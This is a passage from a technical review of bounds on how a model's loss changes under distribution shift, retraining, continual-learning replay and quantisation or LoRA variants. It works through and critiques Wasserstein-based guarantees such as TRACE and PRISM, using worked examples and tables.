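| 4 | f′, from the target sample to Q | generalisation gap of f′ |
| 5 | f′, from Q to P | L(f′)·W1(P, Q) |

L(f) is the Lipschitz constant of f's loss as a function of the input, and ρ is that of the loss as a function of the model's output. Steps 2 and 5 use the basic inequality. By the triangle inequality, the source risk changes by at most

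gap of f + gap of f′ + model-change term + (L(f) + L(f′))·W1 + sampling terms.

TRACE's developers use this breakdown to tell whether a large value comes from the data or from the retraining.

The route through the target is a detour, because both risks are on the source. As with the updated encoder in the first section, each input keeps its label, so

|R_P(f′) − R_P(f)| ≤ ρ·E_P‖f(x) − f′(x)‖.

This bound requires neither W1 nor L. If L(f) and L(f′) are ρ times the Lipschitz constants of f and f′, it is also never looser than the sum of TRACE's model-change and shift terms. This is because the Lipschitz constant of ‖f(x) − f′(x)‖ is at most the sum of the two models' constants, so its source and target averages differ by at most that sum times W1.

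The shorter bound requires unlabelled source inputs, which a developer needs anyway to estimate W1. TRACE's gap terms also require labelled source examples outside the training set, and a developer who has those can measure the source risk of f′ directly. The longer bound through W1 makes sense mainly for developers who have deleted the source inputs and kept only features computed from them.

### Ridge regression with a moving mean

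TRACE illustrates the bound with ridge regression, which fits a linear model w·x by minimising squared error plus λ‖w‖². The labels are w*·x plus noise. Source inputs follow a standard normal distribution, and target inputs follow the same distribution shifted by a vector μ.

W1 is exactly ‖μ‖ here, the distance between the two means. The old weights are w*/(1 + λ), and retraining changes them by

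Δw = λ(μ·w*)μ / ((1 + λ)(1 + λ + ‖μ‖²)).

Because μ appears twice in the numerator, Δw shrinks with the square of ‖μ‖. The source risk is ‖w − w*‖² plus the variance of the noise. If λ = 1 and w* has length 1 and points along μ, the values are as follows:

| W1 = ‖μ‖ | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in weights, ‖Δw‖ | 0.167 | 0.0025 | 0.000025 |
| Change in source risk | 0.139 | 0.0025 | 0.000025 |

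For small shifts, making the shift ten times smaller makes the change in risk a hundred times smaller, but the shift term in the bound only ten times smaller. TRACE mistakenly concludes that both are linear in ‖μ‖, and so that the bound has the correct rate, because its last step treats Δw as linear although its own formula shows that it is quadratic. The model-change term, which TRACE describes as less important, is the one with the correct rate.

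Strictly speaking, the shift term is infinite because squared error has no finite Lipschitz constant on normally distributed inputs. The new model is also better than the old one on the source, because the shifted inputs are larger along μ, so the penalty shrinks the weights less. TRACE bounds only the size of the change, so it can't distinguish this improvement from harm.

### Gradients in place of the Lipschitz constant

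The gaps and the model-change term are the easiest to estimate. For each gap, TRACE compares the loss on the training sample with the loss on held-out examples and adds an allowance for sampling error. The allowances depend on M, the largest possible loss. With ten classes and raw scores clipped between −10 and 10, cross-entropy can reach 22, but TRACE's formula for M gives 12.3. With the correct value of 22 and 10,000 examples, the allowance for label noise alone is 0.66 at 95% confidence.

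The true Lipschitz constant is much harder to obtain. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) shows that even approximating it to within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the number of inputs is provably hard. TRACE replaces it with the 99th percentile of the gradient norm of the loss, measured on held-out source examples for f and on held-out target examples for f′. But *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) explains that gradients at a finite number of points can give only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. A percentile also ignores the largest of these gradients. The guarantee holds only if the percentiles are at least as large as the true constants.

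The estimated bound can miss a large increase in source risk. For example, suppose the source is uniform on [0, 1] and the target is uniform on [0.5, 1.5]. The old model is correct everywhere. The new model is correct above 0.5, but its loss rises from 0 at 0.5 to 1 at 0.495 and stays at 1 below that. The two models agree on every target input, and all the gradients that TRACE measures are zero. Apart from the sampling allowances, the estimated bound is therefore 0, while the source risk rises from 0 to almost 0.5. Comparing the two models' outputs on source inputs would reveal the damage.

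The true Lipschitz constant in this example is 200, which gives a valid but useless bound of 100. The product of the layers' norms could validly replace that constant, but it is at least as large. Tighter valid bounds exist for limited regions. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) goes through a network layer by layer to find which values each neuron can take when the input stays within a given ball, and uses the resulting limits on the neurons' slopes. To replace TRACE's gradients, the ball would have to contain the source, the target and the space between them, which in this example includes the steep stretch.

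### Frozen features and Sinkhorn divergence

TRACE measures gradients with respect to the input but distances between features. The features come from ResNet-50, an image network whose weights stay frozen, and consist of 2,048 numbers per image, rescaled to length 1. To combine the two, TRACE assumes that the feature map h is bi-Lipschitz, meaning that distances between features match distances between images up to constant factors. The bound uses one half of this assumption:

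‖x − x′‖ ≤ c·‖h(x) − h(x′)‖.

No finite c works for all images. An image of the usual size for this network has about 150,000 pixel values, and no continuous map can compress all such images into 2,048 numbers without giving some different images identical features. A finite c may exist for natural photographs, but TRACE does not measure it. Its test of deployment decisions omits c, and its rankings replace c with a constant that makes the shift term typically as large as the model-change term. That constant is unrelated to distances between images. If both models were heads on the frozen encoder, one could take gradients with respect to the features and would not need c.

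TRACE also replaces W1 with the Sinkhorn divergence, which is much faster to compute. It adds ε times a KL term to the transport cost, the same kind of penalty that Chen and Xia use. The algorithm starts from a matrix with the entries exp(−cost/ε) and alternately rescales its rows and columns until they add up to the right masses. The penalty spreads mass out, so even the cost C of moving a distribution onto itself is positive. The divergence corrects for this:

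S(P, Q) = C(P, Q) − ½C(P, P) − ½C(Q, Q).

If the cost of a move is the p-th power of its length, S approaches the p-th power of the Wasserstein-p distance as ε shrinks. *Learning Generative Models with Sinkhorn Divergences* (2017) gives this limit up to a constant factor. TRACE uses squared lengths, so it approximates the square of the Wasserstein-2 distance, not W1. If all features move by 0.1 in the same direction, W1 is 0.1 but S is 0.01. In one of TRACE's experiments, the reported distance falls from 0.0182 to 0.0034. Using the square roots of these values, 0.13 and 0.06, would make the shift term 7 to 17 times larger. When ε is large, S with squared lengths measures only the difference between the means, so it cannot distinguish two distributions that have the same mean but different spreads.

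### A million samples in 2,048 dimensions

Step 5 needs W1 between P and Q, but TRACE can only compute distances between samples. Its guarantee therefore includes an error term proportional to

(log(4/δ)/n)^(1/d),

for n samples in d dimensions and a failure probability of δ. The term relies on concentration inequalities from *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure* (2013). With d = 2,048, δ = 0.05 and a million samples, this factor is 0.994, and reducing it to 0.5 would take about 10⁶¹⁷ samples. Features of length 1 are never more than 2 apart, so an error of this size makes the bound nearly worthless.

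One reply is that features don't fill all 2,048 dimensions. Weed and Bach (2017), in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, prove that the convergence rate depends on the distribution's intrinsic dimension, which is the exponent d for which it takes about r^(−d) balls of diameter r to cover almost all of the mass. Gong, Boddeti and Jain (2018), in *On the Intrinsic Dimensionality of Image Representations*, estimated an intrinsic dimension of 19 for 512-dimensional ResNet features.

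With d = 19, the factor for a million samples falls from 0.994 to 0.52. That is still large, and halving it would take about 500,000 times as many samples. The bound also depends on a constant, which is about 54 in Weed and Bach's finite-sample theorem for a space of diameter 1. The theorem's bound for a million samples is therefore 26, although W1 can't exceed 1 in such a space. The actual error may be far smaller, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

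The result for clustered data is more encouraging. If the distribution lies in m balls of radius Δ, the expected error is at most 12√(m/n) for any sample size n up to m/(4Δ²), whatever the dimension. For 100 clusters of radius 0.01 and 250,000 samples, the bound is 0.24. A good classifier's features may well cluster by class, though probably not this tightly.

TRACE doesn't actually need the error term if it uses the exact W1 between the samples. By duality, some function with Lipschitz constant 1 has a gap of exactly W1(P, Q) between the two distributions. Its gap between the samples can't exceed the samples' W1, and its two sample averages are close to their expectations. For points at most 2 apart, this gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

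W1(P, Q) ≤ W1 between the samples + 4√(log(2/δ)/(2n)).

With a million samples and δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.005 in any dimension. In high dimensions, the W1 computed from samples is too large, so the bound is loose but still valid. Weed and Bach also prove that, in any dimension, the distance from a sample to its distribution stays close to its average. In a space of diameter 1, the distance for a sample of 10,000 points has at most about a 0.03% chance of exceeding its average by 0.02 or more. An estimate can therefore be far too high but nearly the same from one sample to the next, which may be enough for ranking shifts.

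This argument doesn't cover the Sinkhorn divergence, which can be smaller than the true distance. *Sample Complexity of Sinkhorn divergences* (2018) shows that its sampling error falls as 1/√n, but with a constant that grows as ε shrinks. *Faster Wasserstein Distance Estimation with the Sinkhorn Divergence* (2020) proves a version for squared lengths in which the constant includes a factor of ε^(−d/2) for even d. That factor is 10¹⁰²⁴ for TRACE's ε of 0.1 and 2,048 dimensions. *Minimum intrinsic dimension scaling for entropic optimal transport* (Stromme, 2023) improves on such results by showing that only the smaller of the two distributions' intrinsic dimensions matters, measured at a single distance scale that depends on ε.

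Subtracting C(P, P) and C(Q, Q) corrects for the penalty, but it doesn't remove the sampling error. In tests on three image datasets with 1,000 samples, *Geometry-Aware Optimal Transport* (2026) found that extrapolating to ε = 0 was hardly better than doing nothing, because the sampling error dominated. Using an estimate of the intrinsic dimension helped. Another option is to subtract the distance between two independent samples from the same distribution, much as Chen and Xia do. Papp and Sherlock (2022), in *Bounds on Wasserstein distances between continuous distributions using independent samples*, prove how this affects estimates of the squared Wasserstein-2 distance. If the two distributions differ only in their means, the result is correct on average. It is still an upper bound on average if the two samples come from the less spread-out distribution, in the sense that the optimal map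 onto that distribution never increases the distance between two points. If they come from the more spread-out one, the result is too low on average.

### Sliced and smoothed distances

Another option is to change the distance. Sliced distances project both distributions onto a line, where W1 is easy to compute by sorting the points, and take the average or the maximum over all directions. Nietert, Sadhu and colleagues (2022) prove in *Statistical, Robustness, and Computational Guarantees for Sliced Wasserstein Distances* that for log-concave distributions, such as normal ones, the error in estimating the average version from n samples falls as 1/√n. If the variance in every direction stays bounded, the constant doesn't grow with the dimension d. The error for the maximum version scales as √(d/n), up to logarithmic factors.

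L times the average-sliced distance doesn't bound the change in loss. If all points move by 1 in one direction of a 2,048-dimensional space, the average-sliced distance is only 0.018, because most directions are nearly perpendicular to the movement. The max-sliced distance is 1, and L times this distance bounds the change if the expected loss depends on a single projection of z, as it can with a linear score. A general loss can depend on many projections, so the bound may not hold.

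Smoothing adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to both distributions before comparing them. *Statistical inference with regularized optimal transport* (2022) shows that the result is still a proper distance. It is also easier to estimate in high dimensions, but it can be smaller than the unsmoothed distance by up to about 2σ√d, which is 0.9 for σ = 0.01 and 2,048 dimensions. However, L times the smoothed distance bounds the change in loss for a model that adds the same noise to its representations when in use.

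### Twenty candidates and two ways of choosing images

The first tests of TRACE used points in a plane, where the dimension causes no difficulty. They moved and rotated two clouds of points, or twisted two interlocking half-moons, and compared a simplified TRACE score with the actual change in source risk. The rank correlation, which is 1 if two quantities put all cases in the same order, was 0.98 for the clouds. For the half-moons it was 0.82 with Sinkhorn divergence and 0.76 with MMD.

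The bound was loose, at 34 to 131 times the actual change in seven example runs. For the clouds, almost all of it came from the model-change term. When a cloud moved by 1, the source risk changed by 0.71 and the bound was 32.7, of which the shift term contributed 0.005.

The most practical test used DomainNet, a collection of images in several styles. The old model was trained on photographs, and the developers fine-tuned 20 candidates on sketches. The TRACE score had a rank correlation of 0.944 with the change in risk on photographs, compared with 0.874 (ignoring the sign) for a baseline that uses only the model's confidence in its predictions. TRACE detected harmful candidates, defined here as those that raised this risk by more than 0.13, with an AUROC of 1.000, compared with 0.980 for the baseline.

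At that threshold, 11 candidates were harmful and 9 were not, which makes 99 pairs of one harmful and one harmless candidate. The baseline's AUROC of 0.980 means that it put two of these pairs in the wrong order. At the other two thresholds in the test, both methods had the same AUROC. W1 barely affected the result, because all candidates had learned from sketches and the distance between photographs and sketches was nearly the same for each. The developers acknowledge that the score amounted to the model-change term. The test therefore shows that candidates whose outputs differ more from the old model's tend to lose more accuracy on the source, but it provides little evidence for the Wasserstein part of the bound.

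In another experiment, the developers adapted the photograph model to paintings by labelling 50 images at a time. One policy chose images whose features were close to those of the photographs in W1 distance, and the other used MMD instead. The table shows the change in source error in percentage points and the average difference between the outputs of the old and new models.

| Labelled paintings | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 |
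|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in source error, W1 policy | 5.82 | 8.71 | 6.76 | 5.71 | 5.11 |
| Change in source error, MMD policy | 3.35 | 3.69 | 2.21 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Difference in outputs, W1 policy | 42.2 | 48.9 | 47.0 | 45.4 | 44.7 |
| Difference in outputs, MMD policy | 27.8 | 39.1 | 55.0 | 53.5 | 66.6 |

TRACE argues that the growing difference in outputs shows the MMD policy made the model unstable, and that this instability caused poor results on the source. But the MMD policy had the smaller change in source error in every round, including the last (4.48 against 5.11). Across all ten models, the rank correlation between the difference in outputs and the change in error is only 0.04. A developer who relied on the model-change term would have rejected the better of the two final models.

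The bound was also vacuous in this experiment. Its values ranged from 40 to 80, while cross-entropy with clipped scores and DomainNet's 345 classes can't exceed 26. The developers report ratios of 6 to 30 between the bound and the change in risk, but they calculated these ratios by dividing a bound on cross-entropy by a change in error measured in percentage points.

### Sensitivity along the direction of drift

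L·W1 assumes that the inputs move in the direction to which the loss is most sensitive. Landers (2026), in *Jacobian-Velocity Bounds for Deployment Risk Under Covariate Drift*, uses the actual direction instead. The model stays frozen while its inputs x_t move with velocity ẋ_t over a period of length T. The bound limits how much the risk r(t) varies over that period:

variance of r ≤ (β²T/π²)·∫ E‖J(x_t)ẋ_t‖² dt.

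J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the model's scores with respect to its inputs, and β limits how fast the loss can change with the scores. The proof starts from Wirtinger's inequality, which states that the variance of a function over a period of length T is at most T/π² times the integral of its squared slope. By the chain rule, the slope of the risk is the average over inputs of the rate at which the loss changes along each input's path. For each input, this rate is at most β‖J(x_t)ẋ_t‖.

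In the first section, a drift of 5 along a coordinate that the head ignored gave a Wasserstein bound of 5, although the loss didn't change. The bound in this section is zero in that case because Jẋ is zero. It can also be fairly tight when the risk changes. If the risk rises steadily by 1 over a period of length 1, its variance is 0.083, and the bound is 0.101 if the chain-rule step is exact. But the bound describes one frozen model over time, so it isn't enough on its own to decide whether a new model may replace the old one.

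Landers also deals with a gap in TRACE's proof. TRACE assumes that the loss is Lipschitz in the input for each fixed label and concludes that the loss averaged over labels is also Lipschitz. That doesn't follow, because the label probabilities can change with the input, as in the first section's example of a label that flips. TRACE's gradients hold the label fixed, so they don't capture this change.

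Landers adds a remainder to the Wasserstein bound on the effect of representation drift and tests it on simulated data where label probabilities vary with the input. In all 400 runs with a model trained to be flat along the drift, the bound held with the remainder and failed without it. Comparing two models on the same source inputs avoids this problem because both are evaluated against the same labels.

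The theory suggests penalising the Jacobian mainly along the directions in which inputs are likely to drift. Landers tried this on a classifier that identifies five gases from 128 sensor readings, using ten batches of data collected over three years. The method estimated four drift directions from the first five batches and was tested on the last five.

| Penalty on the Jacobian | Cross-entropy | Variance of risk over batches | Accuracy |
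|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.15 | 0.646 | 57.6% |
| Four drift directions only | 1.24 | 0.340 | 68.0% |
| All directions equally | 1.27 | 0.021 | 50.3% |
| Strong along the drift, weak elsewhere | 0.99 | 0.179 | 66.0% |

Penalising four random directions instead gave a mean cross-entropy of 2.12, almost as bad as no penalty, so the choice of directions mattered here. In a second study, which predicted a city's power consumption from the weather and the calendar, penalising any two directions seemed to work about equally well. Directions estimated in advance reduced the mean squared error by 36%, and random ones by 37%.

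## Choosing which layer to hold still when a model keeps learning

A model that learns several tasks one after another usually gets worse at the earlier ones. A common remedy is replay, in which developers keep a few examples from each finished task in a buffer and mix them into the training data for later tasks. In *Drift and Dependence*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) bound how much worse such a model does on its tasks as a whole than on its training examples, and use the bound to suggest which layer to stabilise.

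In this setting, each task supplies n examples, and the buffer keeps a random m of them, with m much smaller than n. For an old task, the stored examples are the source and the full task is the target. The generalisation gap is the target risk minus the source risk, summed over all tasks. This gap differs from forgetting, since a model that fails equally on stored and unseen examples has no gap. But replay usually keeps the loss on stored examples low, in which case a bound on the gap also limits the loss on the old tasks.

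### Why fixed examples drift

Before training, a random stored example has the same distribution as any other example of its task. Repeated training on the stored examples then fits the encoder to them. Suppose the buffer contains 20 photographs of cats. Training may move all 20 to z = 1, where the head classifies them correctly, while the representations of other cat photographs are spread evenly between 0.4 and 1. The stored photographs haven't changed, but W1 between their representations and those of the other cat photographs is now 0.3.

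Gong and colleagues first measure this drift with KL. They compare the full task with an average over all the buffers that could have led to the same encoder weights. This removes ordinary sampling error and makes the drift zero at the input layer. But if only one buffer could have produced those weights, the average is just that buffer, with all its mass on at most m points. Its KL divergence from a continuous distribution is then infinite, as in the first section. Adding random noise to the training updates can avoid this, because many buffers could then have led to the same weights.

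### Drift times sensitivity

The alternative is to use W1. For each layer l, let D_l be the W1 distance between the training examples and the full task, summed over tasks. It compares pairs of a representation and a label. Let s_l be the sensitivity of everything above layer l:

s_l = ρ0·max(1, product of ρ_h‖W_h‖ over all layers h above l).

Here ρ0 is the Lipschitz constant of the loss, ρ_h is that of the activation function in layer h (1 for ReLU), and ‖W_h‖ is the operator norm of the layer's weights. The theorem states that

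generalisation gap ≤ the minimum over all layers l of E[s_l·D_l],

where the expectation is over the random choice of data and the randomness of training.

The proof applies the basic inequality at a fixed layer l. The layers above l and the loss together form a function of (z, y) with Lipschitz constant s_l, so each task's gap is at most s_l times its W1 distance. Summing over tasks bounds the total gap by s_l·D_l. This holds for every layer, including the input, so the smallest of these products is also a valid bound.

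The maximum with 1 is there because labels don't pass through the network. Even if the later layers shrink every difference in z, a difference in y still reaches the loss at full size. The proof therefore requires a loss that is Lipschitz in the label as well as the prediction, although the condition in the theorem covers only the prediction. Cross-entropy meets this requirement only if the predicted probabilities are bounded away from zero.

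D_l uses the actual buffer, while the KL version uses an average over buffers. D_l therefore includes sampling error and is positive even at the input layer.

Gong and colleagues expect drift to grow with depth, because deeper representations are more specific to a task, and sensitivity to fall, because fewer layers remain to amplify a difference. The product would then be smallest somewhere in the middle. For example, a network with four layers might have these values:

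| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Sensitivity | 16 | 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Product | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

Layer 2 has the smallest product, so under this rule it is the layer to stabilise. Developers could freeze the network up to that layer, or use feature distillation, which penalises changes in the layer's output. The choice makes some sense because halving the drift at layer 2 alone lowers the bound from 0.8 to 0.4. Halving it only at layer 3 gives 0.5, only at layer 4 gives 0.75, and only at layer 1 leaves the bound at 0.8.

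However, freezing and distillation reduce a different kind of drift from the one D_l measures. They keep a stored example's representation close to its earlier value, whereas D_l compares the stored examples with the full task under the current encoder. If developers freeze the encoder after it has moved the 20 cats to z = 1, W1 stays at 0.3. Freezing may prevent the encoder from adapting further to the buffer, but the theorem doesn't quantify this effect.

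### The bound is always smallest at the output

The minimum over layers comes from He, Yu and Goldfeld (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*. They studied ordinary training on a single task and called the layer with the smallest product the "generalization funnel layer". They used this layer, which gives the tightest bound, to help explain why the network generalises, but did not propose holding it still.

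He et al. also proved a KL bound that never increases with depth, because processing two distributions in the same way can't make them easier to tell apart. W1 can increase from one layer to the next, since a layer can stretch distances. They concluded that the W1 bound might be smallest at an intermediate layer.

But the bound multiplies W1 by the sensitivity, and this product is never smaller at an intermediate layer than at the output. The layers above l stretch the distance between two pairs (z, y) by at most max(1, product of ρ_h‖W_h‖). By the push-forward inequality from the first section, D_L at the output is at most this factor times D_l. No layers remain above the output, so the sensitivity there is just ρ0. Therefore

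s_L·D_L = ρ0·D_L ≤ ρ0·max(1, product of ρ_h‖W_h‖)·D_l = s_l·D_l.

Intermediate layers can at best match the output, in both the original theorem and the replay version. The values in the four-layer example are therefore impossible if the drifts are exact and the sensitivities come from the formula. Sensitivity falls from 4 to 2 between layers 2 and 3, so layer 3 stretches distances by at most a factor of 2. A drift of 0.2 could then grow to at most 0.4, not to 0.5.

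He et al. illustrate their theorem with a ten-layer linear network, where they find that the bound is smallest at layer 3, 5 or 7, depending on how they choose the weights. Their calculation assumes that the later layers don't amplify anything. But their weights make the scale at the supposed funnel layer a fifth of the final scale, so the later layers must amplify by a factor of 5. When this factor is included, the output layer has the smallest bound in all three cases.

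Gong and colleagues leave out the maximum with 1 when they define the funnel layer for replay. Without it, the minimum can fall at an intermediate layer if the later layers shrink distances and the labels differ between buffer and task, but the product is then no longer a guaranteed bound.

### Measured minima in the middle

In their experiments, Gong and colleagues found the smallest product at intermediate layers. The theorem's bound can't produce this result when computed with exact values, so the result must come from their approximations.

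Drift was measured with the average-sliced W1 distance, which gives a smaller value for the same movement when there are more coordinates. A movement of 1 in one direction counts as 0.08 in 100 dimensions but 0.64 in two. A layer that passes the same movement on to fewer coordinates therefore seems to create drift.

For large networks, they also replaced the sensitivity with the norm of the Jacobian measured at actual data points, which is only a lower bound on the true Lipschitz constant. The worst-case product of the layers' constants was many orders of magnitude too large to be useful. These were residual networks, in which each block adds its input to the output of a branch, so the Lipschitz constant of a block is at most 1 plus that of its branch. With 16 blocks whose branches have constant 1, the bound is already 65,536.

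The first experiment used a four-layer network on tasks of separating two normal distributions, so the full distribution of each task was known. It measured sensitivity as the worst-case product of norms. Drift first fell and then rose with depth, and the product of drift and sensitivity was smallest at layer 2.

The second used residual networks of four depths, from ResNet-10 to ResNet-34, on two image benchmarks. Split-CIFAR-100 has ten tasks of ten classes each, and Split-TinyImageNet has twenty such tasks. The buffer held 2,000 images. Across twelve combinations of replay method, benchmark and depth, the product was always smallest at an intermediate layer. Drift was large at the input and at the final representation and small in between, whereas the theory had suggested it would rise steadily with depth.

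The minimum was also broad. Between 30% and 47% of the intermediate layers had products within 20% of the smallest, so Gong and colleagues describe a region instead of a single layer. The minimum moved to later layers in deeper networks, with a rank correlation of 0.8 to 1.0. This is weak evidence because there were only four depths, and a minimum that always lay halfway through the network would show the same pattern.

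### Whether the predicted layer is the best one to stabilise

Gong and colleagues tested this with feature distillation on individual blocks. Stabilising an intermediate block worked better than stabilising a block at either end of the network or using no distillation. But the difference between the two blocks nearest the minimum was not statistically significant, and they give no accuracy figures for this test. The experiment supports stabilising a middle block but doesn't show that the layer with the smallest product is the best choice.

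They also checked whether the product predicts forgetting, measured as the loss of accuracy on an old task when the model learns the next one. The table gives correlations after controlling for the order and age of the tasks. Gradient alignment measures how closely the updates for old and new examples match in direction. Of the three replay methods, experience replay mixes in stored examples, DER++ also trains the model to reproduce its earlier outputs, and iCaRL classifies an image by comparing it with the average representation of each class.

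| Correlation with forgetting | Product, CIFAR-100 | Product, TinyImageNet | Alignment, CIFAR-100 | Alignment, TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience replay | −0.37 | −0.30 | −0.95 | −0.80 |
| DER++ | −0.04 | −0.13 | −0.79 | −0.65 |
| iCaRL | −0.09 | +0.07 | +0.08 | +0.13 |

A larger product permits a larger gap, so the product should correlate positively with forgetting. Gong and colleagues describe the negative correlations for experience replay as having the correct sign. A negative sign is correct for gradient alignment, which should reduce forgetting, but not for the product. The correlations may be negative because a task the model has mostly forgotten has a large drift but little accuracy left to lose.

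The product of drift and sensitivity did correlate positively (0.26) with the current error on old tasks in the one setting where Gong and colleagues report this correlation, iCaRL on Split-CIFAR-100. Drift alone had the same correlation, so multiplying by the sensitivity did not improve the correlation. Gong and colleagues call the product the weakest of their diagnostics on real benchmarks.

### Writing only to an n-gram memory

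A more radical option is to freeze almost every layer. Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, studied a 48-layer language model with a built-in n-gram memory, which is a large table of vectors. The model uses the last two or three tokens to look up vectors in the table, then feeds them into its hidden states at the second layer. New training can change the table while all other weights stay frozen.

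Wu measures the distance between the old and new representations of the same input, not W1 between distributions. If training changes several layers, each adds drift that later layers may amplify, so the bound on output drift is a sum over layers, not a minimum. If only the table changes, the sum has a single term.

After seven tasks, updating only the table had changed the model's final representations by 26% for general mathematics inputs and 15% for code. Two versions of LoRA, which trains small additional matrices throughout the network, changed them by 64% to 97% for mathematics and 35% to 39% for code. But the new tasks interfered with each other inside the table, and the loss on earlier tasks rose as much as it did with one of the LoRA versions. Low drift on general inputs did not prevent forgetting, which had a rank correlation of 0.85 with drift on the old tasks' own inputs.

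Wu (2026), in *Delta N-gram*, splits the remaining term by table row:

mean squared drift ≤ C·(sum over rows j of m_j·‖ΔT_j‖²).

The overlap m_j is the average number of times a test input reads row j, counting all tokens up to the point of measurement. The displacement ΔT_j is the change in that row. Suppose every input reads one row once, and that row has moved by 0.1. Another row has moved by 2, but only 5% of inputs read it. The first row contributes 1 × 0.1² = 0.01 and the second contributes 0.05 × 2² = 0.2, so the rarely read row contributes more. Rows that the test inputs never read contribute nothing, however far they have moved.

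The constant C covers the lookup mechanism and the frozen layers, and it is finite only under three conditions. The memory must enter the network at a single place. As the table moves in a straight line from its old to its new values, the inner products that control the memory's gates must not change sign. The frozen layers must also be Lipschitz on a convex set that contains the old and new memory inputs and the line between them. This Lipschitz condition can fail because the model sends each token to 10 of 512 expert subnetworks, and the output can jump when a token switches experts. The condition holds if every token keeps the same experts along the whole line. Otherwise the bound needs extra terms for the jumps.

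Wu tested the idea with a small network that writes to the table without computing gradients. After 35,000 writes, representations of mathematics inputs had changed by 188% at the second layer, so some tokens probably switched experts. Wu still used overlap and displacement to trace the drift to eight rows for a colon followed by a line break. Every training example wrote to these rows, changing them by 4 to 10 times their original length, and every mathematics question read them. Resetting them reduced the drift to 2.9% at the second layer and from 41.8% to 18.8% at the output.

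But the drift had been useful. The writes had lowered the model's loss on the mathematics answers from 0.904 to 0.846, and resetting the eight rows raised it to 0.902.

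## Comparing a language model with its quantised and fine-tuned variants

Developers often turn one language model into dozens of variants. Quantisation stores the weights in fewer bits so that the model fits on smaller hardware, and LoRA fine-tuning adapts the model to a new task. *PRISM* (Lin and Sun, 2026) bounds how far a variant's cross-entropy can differ from its base model's. The comparison uses the same inputs and labels for both models, so the bound doesn't need the joint error or any other term for mismatched labels.

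The encoder is the whole network up to its last layer. The head is a single matrix H with one vector h_j for each token in the vocabulary. The score of token j is z·h_j, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

### The slope of the loss in the last layer

If y is the right token, the cross-entropy is log Σ_j exp(z·h_j) − z·h_y. Its gradient with respect to z is

Σ_j p_j·h_j − h_y = Σ_{j≠y} p_j·(h_j − h_y),

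where p_j is the probability that the model gives to token j. The two sides are equal because the probabilities add up to 1. The weights on the right add up to 1 − p_y, so the gradient can't be longer than the longest of the differences h_j − h_y. The loss therefore has a Lipschitz constant in z of at most

D = the largest distance between any two token vectors.

No smaller constant works for every z and every label, because the slope is close to D when y is one token of the most distant pair and the model gives the other a probability close to 1. Chen and Xia's constants for a softmax head depend on the same distance.

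The standard constant is √2 times the operator norm of H. Lin and Sun calculate that it is 133.8 for Llama-3.1-8B, where D is 2.61, and 220.9 for Qwen3-8B, where D is 3.46. These constants are about 51 and 64 times D because the operator norm measures the combined change in all scores, including any change they have in common. If Llama's 128,256 token vectors shared a component of length 0.26, moving z by 1 along it would raise every score by 0.26, a combined change of 0.26 × √128,256 ≈ 93. Multiplying by √2 gives 132, almost the whole standard constant. But raising every score equally changes no probability, and the shared component cancels in D.

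### Scale, shape and head

Let z be the base model's representation of an input and z′ the variant's. The proof uses a hybrid that feeds z′ to the base model's head as an intermediate step between the base model and the variant. Moving from the base model to the hybrid changes only the representation, so the risk changes by at most D·E‖z − z′‖, which is at most D·√(E‖z − z′‖²).

Let ρ and ρ′ be the root-mean-square lengths of z and z′, and let Ω = E[z·z′]/(ρρ′), a kind of average cosine. Then

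E‖z − z′‖² = ρ² + ρ′² − 2E[z·z′]
= ρ² + ρ′² − 2ρρ′Ω
= (ρ − ρ′)² + 2ρρ′(1 − Ω).

The first term is the scale mismatch and the second is the shape mismatch. If every representation grows by 10%, Ω is 1 and only the scale term is positive. If every representation keeps its length but turns by 20°, Ω is 0.94 and only the shape term is positive. The split is exact, but the names are slightly imprecise because some changes in length count as shape. This happens, for example, when half the representations grow and the others shrink so that ρ stays the same.

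The second step, from the hybrid to the variant, changes only the head, from H to H′. Cross-entropy has a slope of at most √2 in the scores, so this step adds at most √2 times the root-mean-square change in the vector of scores. The full theorem is

change in risk ≤ D·√((ρ − ρ′)² + 2ρρ′(1 − Ω)) + √2·√(E‖(H − H′)z′‖²).

LoRA and several quantisation methods leave the head unchanged, so the last term is zero. The theorem also allows an orthogonal map W, a rotation or reflection, to align the two sets of representations first. W preserves lengths, so the split still holds with Wz′ in place of z′, and the head term compares HW with H′.

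The head term is weighted by the data, so a difference between the heads adds nothing to it in directions in which z′ has no component. However, the term grows with the size of the vocabulary. For example, adding 0.1 to all 128,256 scores changes no probability, but it makes the head term 51.

### Why each input needs its own partner

The theorem uses the distance between each input's two representations. Once W has aligned the representations, this paired distance is at least the W1 distance between their two distributions, as in the first section.

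W1 itself would not give a valid bound, because a variant could ruin the predictions by swapping representations among inputs while leaving W1 at zero. For the sign-flipping encoder, ρ = ρ′ = 1 and Ω = −1, so the root-mean-square distance is 2. The reflection W = −1 would reduce this distance to zero, but the failure would then appear in the head term, which would compare −H with H.

The paired distance is also much easier to estimate than W1. Like TRACE's model-change term, it is an average over inputs, so its sampling error falls as 1/√n even with 4,096 coordinates, and computing it doesn't require solving a transport problem.

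The paired distance can be large even when the predictions haven't changed. As Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) explain in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, the rescaling argument from the first section works for any invertible linear map. W can undo only rotations and reflections. If a variant of Llama doubled every representation and halved the weights of its head, its predictions would stay the same, but the feature term with W = I would be about 360.

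Quantisation and LoRA start from the base model's own coordinates, so they are unlikely to cause such changes. This reasoning doesn't apply to distillation, which trains a new model to imitate an old one. Nielsen and colleagues stress that two models can be arbitrarily close in KL divergence while no linear map brings their representations close together. But they also prove that if the models' scores are close, their representations are similar up to a linear map. Lin and Sun mention distilled models as a use for their bound but don't test it between a student and its teacher.

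### Ranking the variants

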